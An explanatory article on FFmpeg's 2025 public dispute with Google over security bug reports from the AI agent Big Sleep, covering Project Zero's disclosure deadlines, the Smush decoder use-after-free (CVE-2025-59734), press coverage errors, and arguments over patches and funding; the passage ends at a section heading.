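# FFmpeg's 2025 dispute with Google over bug reports from the AI agent Big Sleep

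## What are FFmpeg and Big Sleep, and what deadlines does Google set?

FFmpeg is a free, open-source collection of software for recording, converting and streaming audio and video. Big Sleep is an AI agent for finding security bugs. It was built by Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Project Zero, Google's team that looks for unknown security bugs in widely used software. In October and November 2025, FFmpeg's developers publicly criticised Google over bugs that Big Sleep had found in their code. They objected that a very rich company was giving work to volunteers and setting a date for publishing the bugs, without providing fixes or money. The dispute involved older questions about who should fix the free software that large companies build on, and how long the finder of a security bug should keep it secret.

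### FFmpeg and the people who maintain it

Most people who watch video on a computer use FFmpeg without knowing it. A codec is a method of compressing audio or video, and a decoder is the code that turns the compressed file back into pictures and sound. FFmpeg contains decoders for many formats, including the 1990s LucasArts game format at the centre of the dispute. Google security engineers Jurczyk and Coldwind (2014) listed Chrome and the media players VLC, MPlayer and xine among the programs that use FFmpeg. The Linux news site It's FOSS added Firefox, YouTube and Kodi in *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"*.

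Volunteers write nearly all of this code, according to It's FOSS, and also maintain it by reviewing changes, fixing faults and putting out releases. The site has reported one grant to the project, $100,000 from an Indian initiative called FLOSS/fund, which is not much for software used in Chrome and YouTube. The video company obe.tv, which called FFmpeg a critical part of its products, helped the project by using spare rack space in its office to test the decoders.

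FFmpeg's developers write in C and in assembly language, in which the programmer writes the processor's instructions almost directly. Both languages produce fast code but don't check that a program stays within the memory it has set aside. The US cybersecurity agency CISA classes C as "memory-unsafe" for this reason, as IT Brew (2024) noted.

Decoders are especially exposed because a video format is full of sizes, counts and offsets, any of which a stranger may have falsified, and the programmer has to remember to check each one. Suppose a video file gives its picture size as 320 by 200, and the decoder sets aside 64,000 bytes, one for each pixel. Later, the file contains an instruction to paint something at row 250. If the programmer forgot to compare that number with the height, the decoder writes past the end of the picture, over whatever the program was keeping there. This is a buffer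 overflow. In a related fault, the use-after-free, a program goes on using a piece of memory after releasing it. These faults usually cause a crash, but sometimes an attacker who chooses the bytes in the file can take control of the program.

Security bugs in public software often receive a CVE, an entry in a public catalogue that gives the bug a number and a description. The number doesn't indicate how dangerous the bug is; severity is scored separately. Both a crash involving a forgotten game format and a security hole in a browser can have a CVE.

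### Google's earlier bug hunting

By the time of the dispute, Google had been looking for bugs in FFmpeg for more than a decade, mostly by fuzzing, which means automatically feeding a program many malformed inputs to make it fail. Jurczyk and Coldwind began with about 500 processor cores, simple random changes, and sample files from public collections and FFmpeg's own test suite. They later used 2,000 cores, more sophisticated ways of corrupting the files, and samples that exercised more of the code. They ran several dozen rounds over two years, each typically producing fewer crashes than the one before.

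By January 2014, FFmpeg's change history listed 1,120 fixes crediting the engineers Jurczyk and Coldwind. Only some of these concerned security, and the faults ranged from division errors to writes outside an array. The two engineers still advised people not to open untrusted media files with FFmpeg until fuzzing stopped finding failures, or else to run it with restricted privileges.

The division of labour that FFmpeg attacked in 2025 was already in place in 2012, on friendlier terms. Google provided the computers and found the crashes, and FFmpeg's developers fixed the bugs. Michael Niedermayer, then FFmpeg's maintainer, submitted the first fix in January 2012, and Jurczyk and Coldwind thanked the developers for their hard work.

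Google later set up a permanent service, OSS-Fuzz, which fuzzes open-source projects for free and reports the failures to them. The service relies on a harness, a small program that passes test inputs to the code. If the harness leaves out a component, OSS-Fuzz won't find the bugs in it, however long it runs. The first bug in real-world software that Google credited to Big Sleep was in a component that the harness had left out.

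### How Big Sleep finds a bug

That bug was in SQLite, a widely used database engine, and Project Zero (2024) published the agent's working in enough detail to follow each step. At the time, the agent ran on Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Pro. The team gave it a recent change to SQLite's code, along with the developers' note explaining the change, and asked it to look for related faults still present in the current code. Programmers who repair one mistake often leave a similar one nearby, and a known starting point narrows the model's search.

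The agent read the change and formed a rough hypothesis that SQLite might mishandle some search conditions on "virtual tables", whose contents a piece of code supplies on request. It ran a test in a debugger, a tool for watching a program as it executes. The test failed because it needed a module missing from that copy of SQLite. The agent then searched the source code for another virtual table, found generate_series, and wrote new tests using it until SQLite crashed.

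The crash came from a slightly different mistake than the one the agent had set out to find. SQLite uses the column number −1 as a special marker for a row's identifier. One function did not account for this and subtracted 1 from the marker, which gave position −2 in a list whose positions start at 0. A check in the test copy stopped the program there. Ordinary releases lack that check, and in the team's tests SQLite went on to write into memory just before the start of the list, which an attacker could probably exploit. The agent produced a summary of the cause and a one-line query that triggers the crash.

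SQLite's developers fixed the bug in 2024, on the day they heard of it and before it reached an official release. The OSS-Fuzz harness did not include generate_series. The team also failed to find the bug in 150 hours of processor time with a different fuzzer that could reach that component. Project Zero still thought a fuzzer built for a specific target would probably do at least as well as Big Sleep. In July 2025, Joyce (2025) reported in Google's *Cloud CISO Perspectives* that Big Sleep, with leads from the company's threat analysts, had identified another SQLite bug that attackers were about to use. Joyce added that Google was also deploying the agent on other open-source projects.

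On 4 August 2025 Heather Adkins, a Google vice president for security, announced the first 20 bugs Google had reported from this wider effort. iTnews, in *Google publishes 20 new vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep AI*, said they were in a graphics engine, an image converter, printer filters, a JavaScript engine, an XML tool, the Redis database and a "multimedia framework". Techzine, in *Google's AI Big Sleep discovers twenty new security vulnerabilities in open source*, named two of the projects, ImageMagick and FFmpeg. Google gave all 20 bugs the same fix priority, P2, but rated their possible impact from low to high. It withheld the details because the maintainers had not yet fixed the bugs.

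Big Sleep found and reproduced the bugs by itself, but a human analyst reviewed and verified each report before Google sent it, according to Open Source For You's *Without Human Input, Google's Big Sleep Finds 20 Open Source Vulnerabilities*. This check establishes that a bug is real. The project's maintainers still have to triage it, which means deciding how serious it is for the project and when to deal with it. They also have to fix it unless someone sends a patch, a proposed change to the code. Project Zero's researchers say they often suggest one. In October 2025, Google also introduced CodeMender, an agent that writes patches (Popa and Flynn, 2025, *Introducing CodeMender*).

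### Ninety days, thirty days and one week

A disclosure deadline is the date on which the finder of a bug publishes its details, whether or not anyone has fixed it. Project Zero already had a 90-day deadline when Google (2015) extended the practice to the rest of the company in February 2015. Project Zero (2019) explains the reasons in an FAQ that it has updated since. For over a decade, Google's researchers had let software makers choose the date. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came. Attackers were finding some of the same bugs, so users were at risk even while the details stayed secret.

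An obvious objection to the deadlines is that publishing an unfixed bug helps attackers. Project Zero answered that a typical report covers one link in a longer chain of bugs, and that anyone skilled enough to build the rest could find a substitute for the missing link. It could also point to its record: as of July 2025, 4.5% of the bugs it had reported under a 90-day deadline had been published without a patch. But most of the reports on Project Zero's list for 2025 went to Microsoft, Samsung, Adobe and Google's own product teams. These companies have staff to fix bugs, so if earlier years were similar, the figure is a poor guide to how well volunteers can meet the deadline.

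The version of the rule in force during the dispute dates from April 2021. In a 2020 trial Project Zero had published everything on day 90, fixed or not, hoping that makers would hurry so that users had time to install the patch. They did not noticeably hurry, as Willis (2021), writing for Project Zero, conceded. The replacement, "90+30", separated the time for writing a fix from the time for installing it. It works like this:

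1. Project Zero sends the maker a full technical report, and the 90 days begin.
2. If a fix reaches users within the 90 days, Project Zero publishes the details 30 days after the fix.
3. If there is no fix by day 90, it publishes at once. A maker who expects to finish by day 104 can ask for a 14-day grace period, and the details then come out on day 120.

The deadline is 7 days instead of 90 if attackers are already using the bug. If the software's maker declines to fix a bug, Project Zero makes the report public, marked "WontFix". These rules apply equally to corporations and groups of volunteers.

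On 29 July 2025 Project Zero began a trial of a new step near the start of its disclosure process, called Reporting Transparency. Within about a week of sending a report, it publicly announces that the report exists. Big Sleep's team adopted the trial too, with its own public tracker. The announcements contain very little detail; one entry on Project Zero's list for 2026 gives only a reference number, the name Cisco, the product openh264 (a video codec), the report date of 8 October 2026 and the deadline of 6 January 2027.

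The early notices were meant to shorten what Willis called the "upstream patch gap". After FFmpeg's developers fix a decoder, people watching video in a browser or player stay exposed until the makers of that program adopt the fix and ship an update. With early notice, these "downstream" makers know that a fix may be coming. Willis admitted that the notices might bring "unwelcome noise and attention" to suppliers with nobody downstream, but judged this acceptable because such suppliers were a minority. FFmpeg is close to the ideal case for early notice because so many products are built on it, but its volunteers still face the public attention.

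In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, the security writer Schneier (2025) liked the added pressure to patch, but thought a notice that didn't indicate severity could cause needless panic. He also pointed out that Google gains when confidence in its competitors' products falls.

For example, if Big Sleep reports a bug to FFmpeg on 1 September 2025, Google announces by about 8 September that it has sent FFmpeg a report. If the maintainers do nothing, Google publishes the technical details on 30 November. If they release a fix on 11 October, it publishes them on 10 November.

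Google's 90-day deadline runs from its private report of a bug and is at least ten years older than the 2025 policy of announcing bugs within a week. A common error is to treat the deadline as part of that policy, as It's FOSS did when it wrote that Google announces a bug within a week and that a 90-day clock "then starts". The one-week notice discloses only that the named product has a bug, with no technical details or code for triggering it, but it is also commonly mistaken for publication of the bug itself.

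### The rules in late 2026

Project Zero still described the early notices as part of a trial when it updated its list on 3 November 2026. Ten days later it abandoned 90+30. Under the new rule, set out in *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026), it publishes details 90 days after the report in every ordinary case, whether or not the bug is fixed, with no grace period. The 90 days drop to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. Silvanovich did not list the early notices among the parts to be removed.

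The reason is AI. Language models have made it quicker to find bugs and to work out an attack from a published patch, so waiting 30 days after a patch to publish the details no longer keeps much from attackers. Also, with these models, Project Zero now finds several bugs a week in software where it once found a few a year, so it can no longer negotiate over each one.

For the bug of 1 September 2025, the old and new rules compare as follows.

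| Fix released | Details public under 90+30 | Details public under the November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| 11 October (day 40) | 10 November | 30 November |
| 29 November (day 89) | 29 December | 30 November |
| 10 December (day 100, with grace period) | 30 December | 30 November |
| Never | 30 November | 30 November |

While the period is 90 days, the details of a bug fixed in under 60 days therefore stay private for longer than before. Slower projects get less time than before, and with a 30-day period, nearly all projects will get less.

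Companies that Project Zero consulted warned that a sudden cut would expose unfixed bugs to attackers, and that staff would prioritize bugs with deadlines over more serious bugs without them. Project Zero phased in the change partly for those reasons, which is hard to reconcile with its earlier position that publishing a few unfixed bugs makes no real difference to attackers. Google's own teams also miss deadlines. Five of the six overdue bugs on the 3 November list were in Android or Google's Pixel phones. Silvanovich did not mention Big Sleep, so it is unclear whether the agent's reports will follow the shorter timetable.

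## What did FFmpeg and Google say to each other?

Big Sleep first came up on FFmpeg's mailing list, nearly three months before the public quarrel. Michael Niedermayer, who had written the first fix for Google's fuzzing finds in 2012, posted *fuzzer and security issues* on 6 August 2025, two days after Google announced the first 20 bugs the agent had found. He told the other developers that a surge of new reports was affecting the release schedule (Niedermayer, 2025). He welcomed help with fixes from anyone who had access to the project's security reports or to OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service, as long as they first checked that nobody else had started on the same bug.

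In a follow-up message, Niedermayer wrote that OSS-Fuzz had 57 open FFmpeg issues, 17 of them security vulnerabilities. Several of the 17 already had fixes, and one was in an outside library. He added that new issues were arriving faster, that they now included fully AI-generated reports from "google big sleep", and that this stream of security issues was one reason version 8.0 was late.

The 17 and the 57 both refer to what OSS-Fuzz had found by ordinary fuzzing, not to Big Sleep's reports. Neither Niedermayer nor the press gave a figure for Big Sleep. PiunikaWeb came closest in November, when it described entries on Google's public tracker for bugs reported to FFmpeg in mid-August and September, most of them rated low or medium. It mistakenly took these for some of the 20 bugs announced on 4 August. Google had already reported those 20, so FFmpeg must have received further reports afterwards,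 though it is unclear how many.

### The posts on X

Most of what the public read came from FFmpeg's account on X, and one developer seems to have written much of it. Kieran Kunhya had asked for permission to post there, along with one other developer, in *X (Twitter) Access* (2023). A commenter, compn, who had worked on the project, later wrote that Kunhya did most of the posting. The posts are therefore a poor guide to what FFmpeg's developers thought as a group.

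On 16 October 2025 FFmpeg posted that "arguably the most brilliant engineer in FFmpeg left because of this", referring to the demands of security researchers. It said the engineer had reverse-engineered dozens of codecs by hand, working out how the formats functioned without documentation. Kostya Shishkov, who wrote decoders for FFmpeg before leaving in 2011, tried to identify the engineer in *FFpropaganda*, a 1 November blog post. Shishkov could think of only four people who had reverse-engineered more than ten codecs for the project. Two were still involved and a third had drifted away in the mid-2000s. The fourth, Paul B Mahol, told Shishkov that the post was about someone else, and that the reason for leaving had been the project's refusal to accept new filters.

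Kunhya had given a different explanation for Mahol's departure in August, blaming an attempt to add software-defined radio to FFmpeg without the community's support. The remark survives in *STF 2025 grant request (2025-09-01 target)*, where Niedermayer (2025) quoted it to dispute it. Neither explanation involves security reports. The claim about the engineer looks false unless it referred to someone Shishkov overlooked, although Shishkov agreed with the complaint behind it and also found many security researchers annoying.

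FFmpeg followed this on 17 October with a post saying that it took security issues extremely seriously but that volunteers wrote the fixes. For the next two weeks its account posted mostly about other things, including a row with a YouTuber who had complained about its manners. On 26 October, that row led Niedermayer to call a seven-day vote among the developers on whether to take away access to the account. One developer who voted against any change conceded that Kunhya's style was confrontational, but thought that social networks worked that way and that the attention helped the project.

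On 30 October, while the vote was still open, FFmpeg posted about a patch for the LucasArts Smush format, also called SANM. The patch corrected the first 10 to 20 frames of the 1995 game *Rebel Assault II*. FFmpeg wrote that it aimed "to play every video file ever made". On 31 October it posted about a security report that Big Sleep had made on the same decoder. It asked whether it was fair for trillion-dollar corporations to run AI on "people's hobby code" and then expect volunteers to fix what it found. Later that day it called the finding "CVE slop", using a slang term for worthless AI-generated material.

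FFmpeg's developers had apparently fixed the security bug found by Big Sleep about ten weeks before FFmpeg complained in public. According to a commenter in the Hacker News thread *FFmpeg Dealing with a Security Researcher*, who linked to the records, Google's report was dated 21 August and the developers committed the fix within a day or so. It's FOSS mistook a patch of 30 October, which improved how one old game's video played, for the security fix, and so described the security hole as confined to a few frames of that game.

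People on X asked whether the age of the format mattered. One asked what would happen if someone sent a Smush video designed to trigger the bug but named it cutekitten.mp4. FFmpeg replied by asking whether volunteers who worked on game codecs as a hobby should have to fix bugs from Google's AI-generated reports, which was a fair question but didn't address the risk to someone who opened the file.

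"Slop" was also a poor word for this report. A maintainer of another open-source project, used to worthless reports from people collecting CVEs, began by cursing Google in the Hacker News discussion. Another commenter linked to the report, which had a detailed analysis and exact steps for reproducing the fault. The maintainer withdrew the charge but still said Google should have included a patch.

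FFmpeg was still criticising security researchers on 3 November, when it wrote of "CVE scout badges", implying that researchers collected catalogue numbers the way scouts collect badges. In another post, quoted by PiunikaWeb, it said that security researchers were happy to write "the most ruthless things" about flaws in other people's code but got upset when volunteers asked them for patches.

### Reactions among developers and security researchers

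Some security people sided with FFmpeg's developers, including Boileau and Gray in *FFmpeg has a point*, an episode of the security podcast *Risky Business*. Their show notes include a post by the researcher known as the grugq, who jokingly reversed the two sides' sizes, summing up the affair as "Plucky security researcher Google takes on volunteer open source behemoth FFmpeg".

Some of the sharpest criticism of FFmpeg's posts came from people who had worked on the project. Shishkov read all of the account's posts from October and found that much of the content was reposted praise, boasting about hand-written assembly code, and rudeness to users. On the codec posts, Shishkov suggested that FFmpeg should have added "but selectively" to "we take security very seriously", since it had gone on to say that an old game codec didn't matter as much as a mainstream one. Compn wanted the account shut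 down. Both thought the project had a real grievance about volunteer work but was presenting it badly, and neither was defending Google.

### Google's response

Google seems to have made no official reply to FFmpeg in October or November 2025. It's FOSS, PiunikaWeb and Jacobs's *FFmpeg thanks Google for the bug reporting* all reported the dispute without quoting one. PiunikaWeb and Jacobs presented Google's argument for Reporting Transparency, the early notices it had begun issuing in July, as the company's view. That argument doesn't address whether a company that finds a bug in volunteers' code should also fix it.

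Other people argued Google's side instead, and readers could easily mistake their words for the company's. The remark that "Google never asked a volunteer for a fix" came from a Hacker News commenter who gave no sign of speaking for Google. The security researcher Robert Graham wrote on X that Google had not created the bugs. PiunikaWeb's summary of the pro-Google case included the argument that attackers with similar AI tools would soon have found the same bugs, so Google was only finding them slightly earlier.

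Graham's point is correct, and it answers the complaint that Google is to blame for the state of FFmpeg's code. The decoder would have been just as unsafe if Google had never looked. But FFmpeg's main complaint was about work. Somebody has to read a report, understand it, write a fix and test it, and FFmpeg thought Google should do more of this because it had more money and more engineers. FFmpeg's supporters and critics argued about whether Google should supply patches, give money, or relax its deadlines.

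### Patches

FFmpeg was bluntest about patches, telling the security community to "just submit a patch" in one post that PiunikaWeb quoted. Big Sleep's report had already located and explained the fault, so it seemed odd to leave the fix to a volunteer, especially now that Google had CodeMender to write patches.

Defenders of Google replied that the report was itself a contribution, and an expensive one. One commenter in trollied's *FFmpeg dealing with a security researcher*, a longer copy of the Hacker News thread, estimated that hiring someone skilled enough to find such a bug would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. That figure is a guess, and the price of a service doesn't show that the recipient wanted it. Still, FFmpeg's developers fixed the bug, so they presumably thought the information had some value.

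Google had given FFmpeg more than bug reports. Another commenter searched the project's change history and found plenty of contributions from Google. The company had also paid for years of fuzzing, including the rounds that Google (2014) described. FFmpeg could reasonably answer that most of this help was the kind it was complaining about, because using more computing power to find bugs gives volunteers more bugs to fix.

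In a later Hacker News discussion, a programmer who had received many patches from security researchers for multimedia libraries doubted that patches would have saved the volunteers much time. Someone who knows the code still has to work out whether a patch fixes the underlying fault or only hides the symptom, whether it breaks anything else, and whether similar mistakes remain nearby. The maintainer often ends up rewriting the patch. Shishkov worried that FFmpeg demanded patches without being ready to receive them. A newcomer who sent one might get no reply, or be told that it was terrible and needed redoing along with some unrelated part of the program.

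These objections show that a patch is worth less than it appears, but not that it is worthless, especially if the finder understands the bug well and sends a test with it.

### Money

FFmpeg does not seem to have given Google the ultimatum "Fund us or stop sending bugs", though many people know the dispute by that slogan. It was the headline of an article in The New Stack, a technology news site. Slashdot's *FFmpeg To Google* (2025) reused the headline on 11 November and said that FFmpeg had called on Google to do one or the other. In the posts that It's FOSS and PiunikaWeb quoted, FFmpeg complained about unfairness and asked for patches, but did not tell Google to stop reporting bugs.

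FFmpeg did want money from companies, though. One Hacker News commenter linked to a post of about 1 November and took it to mean that anyone who wanted FFmpeg to be secure in a commercial product should pay its developers for security consulting. A company can donate or hire people, but it can't buy a licence, because FFmpeg won't sell the software on other terms, "not even in exchange for payment", according to its legal page. Mark Atwood, an expert on open-source policy, was making a similar argument at the time. Jacobs reported that he urged Amazon's cloud business and other big users to stop treating FFmpeg like an ordinary supplier, given that many of them had resisted paying it anything.

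The usual reply was that FFmpeg had chosen a licence that lets companies use its work for free, so it could hardly object when they did. This is legally correct, but it leaves open whether a company that earns billions from video should give something back. Even some of Google's defenders thought it should.

Google was paying for some work on open-source projects through Google Summer of Code, which gives newcomers a stipend to write code under a project's guidance. On 27 October, four days before the "hobby code" post, FFmpeg's account reposted a developer's message about the programme's mentor summit. But the stipends don't pay experienced developers to deal with security reports.

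Donations have a similar limitation, because they don't automatically buy anyone's time to fix decoders. FFmpeg announced its $100,000 grant on 29 October, during the dispute. Days earlier, one of its developers had told the mailing list that donations kept the servers running and occasionally paid for travel or hardware, and that the developers had no free access to the money. If Google had donated in November, somebody would still have had to hire a person to do the fixes.

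### Deadlines

FFmpeg discussed deadlines less in its posts than the press did in its coverage. PiunikaWeb wrote that the project objected to a high-pressure deadline set by a giant corporation, but the posts it quoted were about volunteers and patches. The strongest arguments about deadlines came from people outside FFmpeg and Google.

Several people in the discussion of The New Stack's article thought Google should treat small volunteer projects differently from large companies. A deadline can embarrass Microsoft into assigning more staff to a bug, but publishing a volunteer project's unfixed bug may only help attackers. On this view, Google should wait for a patch, however long that takes, or write one itself if it wants the bug fixed sooner.

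Others answered, much as Project Zero had, that secrecy doesn't keep users safe. If Google publishes a vulnerability, users can protect themselves before a fix exists. For example, a website that accepts videos from strangers can switch off the Smush decoder, which it almost certainly doesn't need, and FFmpeg doesn't have to do anything. According to Jacobs, Dan Lorenc of the security company Chainguard similarly argued that publishing vulnerabilities serves the public even when it temporarily adds to the maintainers' burden.

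I find the users' side of this argument persuasive for a widely used program.

 It is weaker where a bug is hard to avoid, since few users can switch off a mainstream decoder while they wait.

People also disagreed about whether a deadline is a demand. One commenter argued that it isn't, because Google publishes the bug either way and FFmpeg is free to do nothing. FFmpeg's public bug tracker already listed crashes and memory faults that had been open for years. Some Slashdot readers asked why the developers hadn't just marked the report "WontFix" if it was slop.

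A public CVE is hard for FFmpeg to ignore because companies that use the software act on it. A Slashdot reader who worked for a large multinational said its security office audited every product several times a year. Any component with an open CVE had to be fixed within a set time, ranging from a few days for the most critical bugs to about half a year for the mildest. A Hacker News commenter said that automated systems then flag FFmpeg, builds stop, and frustrated engineers start harassing the volunteers. Both accounts are anonymous, but they explain how a notice that doesn't formally require FFmpeg to do anything can still create work for it. Much of that pressure comes from FFmpeg's corporate users, so Google could remove only part of it by changing its deadlines.

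The 90-day deadline hardly mattered in the case that started the argument. It would have fallen on 19 November, counting from 21 August, and FFmpeg's developers had apparently fixed the bug by about 22 August.

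## How serious was the bug in the 1990s game codec?

The bug that Big Sleep found in the Smush decoder could have let a disguised video file corrupt the memory of the program opening it. Although the format dates from the 1990s, the faulty code was five months old, and FFmpeg's developers fixed it just before releasing the first version that would have contained it. The bug therefore probably affected only people using development copies of FFmpeg.

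### How the bug worked

Google described the bug and named Big Sleep as its finder in *CVE-2025-59734* (2025), an entry in the public catalogue that the American non-profit MITRE runs.

A Smush video builds its pictures from pieces, each with a width, a height and a position on the screen. The file can contain instructions for the decoder to store a piece and fetch it later, perhaps to draw it somewhere else. The first *Rebel Assault* game uses this for backgrounds and for the cockpit around the player's view. Lauss (2025) added the feature to FFmpeg in March 2025, in *avcodec/sanm*. The new code used the same method as the game, storing a piece's raw data and decoding it again at each fetch. Lauss wanted FFmpeg to play the first game's videos, and reported that almost all of them now worked.

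The fault took several steps:

1. The file tells the decoder to store a piece whose size is invalid. The decoder skips drawing it but doesn't report an error, so the raw data goes into storage anyway.
2. The file later asks for the piece back. The decoder adjusts the position values in the stored data and starts decoding it again.
3. Nothing has yet set the dimensions of the video, so the decoder sets them now and makes new buffers to fit. This can release the buffer that holds the stored piece, while the code reading the piece still refers to the old location.
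4. The decoder reads from the released memory. It then tries to put the original position values back, which writes four bytes there.

The bug is a use-after-free that writes four bytes to memory the program has already freed. Even a write that small can damage the program's records of which memory is free, though Google said only that this could "potentially" happen. An attacker would need to do much more to take control of the program, and nobody seems to have shown that it can be done.

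On 21 August, Niedermayer proposed copying the stored data to a temporary buffer before decoding it. He guessed in *ff-tmp-sanm-unhack (PR #20306)* (Niedermayer, 2025) that the original game's decoder used its buffers "in very strange ways" and that FFmpeg's version had imitated it. Lauss then rewrote the code so that it no longer changed the stored position values and therefore didn't need to restore them. Niedermayer committed the fixes less than four hours after his first proposal. Together they added 34 lines to one file and removed 35.

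### The dates, and the *Rebel Assault II* patch

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 March | The store-and-fetch code enters FFmpeg's development version |
| 21 August | FFmpeg's developers fix the bug, within about a day of Google's report |
| 6 October | Google publishes the CVE entry |
| 30 October | FFmpeg posts about a *Rebel Assault II* patch |
| 31 October | FFmpeg complains about Big Sleep's report |
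| 4 November | The *Rebel Assault II* patch enters the development version |

Google's entry gives the public date as 20 August at 22:00 UTC. That is 00:00 on 21 August in central Europe, so Google probably meant 21 August, the day the fixes appeared in FFmpeg's public change log with Big Sleep's reference number attached. Google's technical description reached the catalogue about six weeks later, still more than three weeks before FFmpeg complained.

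The *Rebel Assault II* patch, which It's FOSS mistook for the security fix, was purely cosmetic. The change log, copied in remotebranch.eu's *Commit graph*, describes a missing visual effect that slightly blurs the outline of an opening aperture in 10 to 20 frames of the game's "RETRY" videos. FFmpeg's post called these the first 10 to 20 frames of the game, apparently because someone misread "opening". Lauss had left the effect out in March after seeing no difference between FFmpeg's pictures and ones captured from the game.

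### Which versions contained the bug?

Google's entry lists version 7.1.1 as affected and recommends upgrading to 8.0. Debian's *CVE-2025-59734* contradicts the claim about 7.1.1. The maintainers of Debian, a widely used version of Linux, traced the fault to the March 2025 store-and-fetch code that FFmpeg's developers wrote for 8.0, and found that 8.0 also contained the fixes. They concluded that none of Debian's packages, including those based on the 7.1 series, had ever been vulnerable.

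Debian's account is more convincing because it fits how the bug works. The bug can occur only if the decoder stores a piece undecoded and decodes it later. Before March, FFmpeg stored the finished picture instead, as the note accompanying the code change shows.

The fix only just made it into FFmpeg 8.0. FFmpeg's *August 2025 Archives by date* (2025) lists a draft announcement of 8.0 shortly before Niedermayer's repair. The release was running late, partly because of the security reports, and would otherwise have contained this bug.

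Ordinary fuzzing might have caught the bug eventually. OSS-Fuzz was already testing the Smush decoder, and its findings led to four fixes between 28 July and 17 August, but none removed this fault. Big Sleep had also found an earlier bug in the same decoder, a write past the end of an array. Niedermayer (2025) fixed that one at the end of July in *avcodec/sanm*. Although the format is old, the decoder was changing quickly in 2025, and new code tends to introduce new bugs.

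### Does it matter that hardly anyone uses the format?

The format's obscurity, which FFmpeg's posts emphasized, doesn't hinder an attacker, who chooses what kind of file to send. FFmpeg identifies a file's format by examining its contents, and according to Google's entry at MITRE, that examination alone could trigger the bug. The person on X who asked about a Smush video named cutekitten.mp4 therefore raised a valid concern for anyone with an affected copy.

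The danger also depends on whether people's copies of FFmpeg include the decoder. One commenter in *FFmpeg Dealing with a Security Researcher* was sure that FFmpeg left the old game codecs out by default. But another listed the codecs in Ubuntu's copy and found Smush among them, and someone else reported the same for Debian. Their checks are more believable than the first commenter's unchecked claim, so these packages did include the decoder. If Debian is right, though, they didn't include the faulty part of it.

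FORCEDENTRY, an attack on iPhones by the spyware company NSO Group that became public in 2021, came up as a precedent in the same discussion. It exploited Apple's decoder for JBIG2, an old format for compressing scanned pages, even though almost nobody sent JBIG2 images through iMessage. The malicious files had names ending in .gif, a disguise much like the one in the kitten question.

FORCEDENTRY shows that a rarely used decoder can be worth attacking, but NSO had a lot of money and skill, and iPhones processed the files without their owners opening anything. FFmpeg's own history is less alarming. A commenter in frontpage's copy of the thread asked for one documented attack through FFmpeg's libraries in twenty years. The best answer was a demonstration by researchers, not a criminal attack. The makers of the messaging app Signal had shown that a malicious file could take over Cellebrite's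 tool for searching phones, which used a nine-year-old copy of FFmpeg.

Anyone who handles strangers' videos can also limit the damage by running the decoder in a sandbox, which keeps an attacker who takes it over from reaching the rest of the system. A company can also build FFmpeg with only the formats it needs. Several commenters assumed that Google did both. People who install a video player at home usually do neither, which is a good reason to report the bug even if Google's own products were safe.

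### Why was the bug both "medium" and "high"?

Google labelled the bug "medium impact" in its bug tracker but gave it 8.7 out of 10, which counts as "high", in its CVE entry. The second rating uses CVSS, a standard scale for the severity of security bugs. A formula calculates the score from a person's answers about how difficult an attack would be and how much harm a successful one would do, but not how likely anyone is to attempt one.

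Google rated an attack as highly complex, which lowers the score. But it judged that a successful attack would seriously harm the secrecy and integrity of data, both in the program and in other systems, which raises the score a lot.

Some of Google's other answers are odd. It put the attacker on a neighbouring network, although a video file can come from anywhere. It also said the bug had no effect on availability, meaning whether the program keeps running. But a crash is the most obvious result of damaged memory records, and Red Hat's *CVE-2025-59734* lists availability as most at risk. Given these answers, I wouldn't put much weight on the 8.7.

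Other assessments gave less reason to expect an attack. CISA recorded no known exploitation and judged that an attack would be hard to automate, though it rated the possible technical impact as "total". Snyk's *CVE-2025-59734 Affecting ffmpeg package, versions* (2025) gives a 0.02% probability that attackers would use the bug within the next 30 days, among the lowest 5% of bugs. The estimate comes from EPSS, a statistical system for forecasting such attacks.

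### A bug in a more common format

By comparison, another FFmpeg bug from the same summer was in the decoder for JPEG 2000, an image format used in digital cinema, so it mattered to more than a few fans of old games. According to GCVE's copy of the catalogue entry, *CVE-2025-9951* (2025), a malicious image could make the decoder write outside its buffer, potentially letting an attacker run code. The entry lists all versions before 8.0 as affected, and CISA noted that a proof of concept, a working demonstration of the fault, already existed.

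This bug's CVSS score was 7.2, lower than the Smush bug's, although it was in a more widely used format and apparently in versions that people had installed. Its EPSS forecast was 0.44% in October 2026, about twenty times Snyk's figure for the Smush bug, though the two estimates may come from different dates. Someone using the CVSS scores to decide which bug to fix first would choose the wrong one.

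It is unclear whether Big Sleep found the JPEG 2000 bug. Google recorded the bug, but the entry doesn't name a finder and lists the means of discovery as "unknown". Niedermayer posted a fix in early August, around the time of his message about the surge in security reports, but that timing doesn't show who found it either.

### Was it "slop"?

FFmpeg's own change log is good evidence that Big Sleep reported a real bug, unlike some AI-generated reports that other open-source projects have received. The developers cited three of the report's test files in the notes to their fixes and credited Big Sleep.

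Google's CVE entry was less careful. Its title calls the bug a buffer overflow, while the text describes a use-after-free, and its list of affected versions is probably wrong. These mistakes spread, because other organisations feed the catalogue into their own systems:

- Red Hat's *CVE-2025-59734 FFmpeg* (2025) appeared within an hour of Google's entry, marked "high".
- OSV's *CVE-2025-59734* (2025), an automatically generated record, lists versions of FFmpeg going back to 0.8 as affected.
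- Snyk warned users of Debian 13 that no fixed version existed, when according to Debian there was nothing to fix.
- In Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-59734* (2025), the security team declined to repair the packages in six releases because the changes were "too intrusive". That would make sense if the older code lacked the feature that the patch repairs.

FFmpeg used the phrase "CVE slop", which would have been a harsh but arguable description of the bug's entry in the CVE catalogue. A company whose security office checks every open CVE could easily have spent time on a bug that its copy of FFmpeg never had. FFmpeg doesn't seem to have made this argument, though.

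## Do AI bug reports overburden volunteers, and do patches or money help?

AI bug reports have overburdened at least some open-source projects. In 2025 maintainers complained mostly about false reports, which they wasted time triaging. By the spring of 2026 the reports were much better, and small teams struggled to fix real bugs as fast as other people found them. Although FFmpeg called it "slop", Big Sleep's report on the Smush decoder was an early example of an accurate report that still made work for maintainers.

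### False reports

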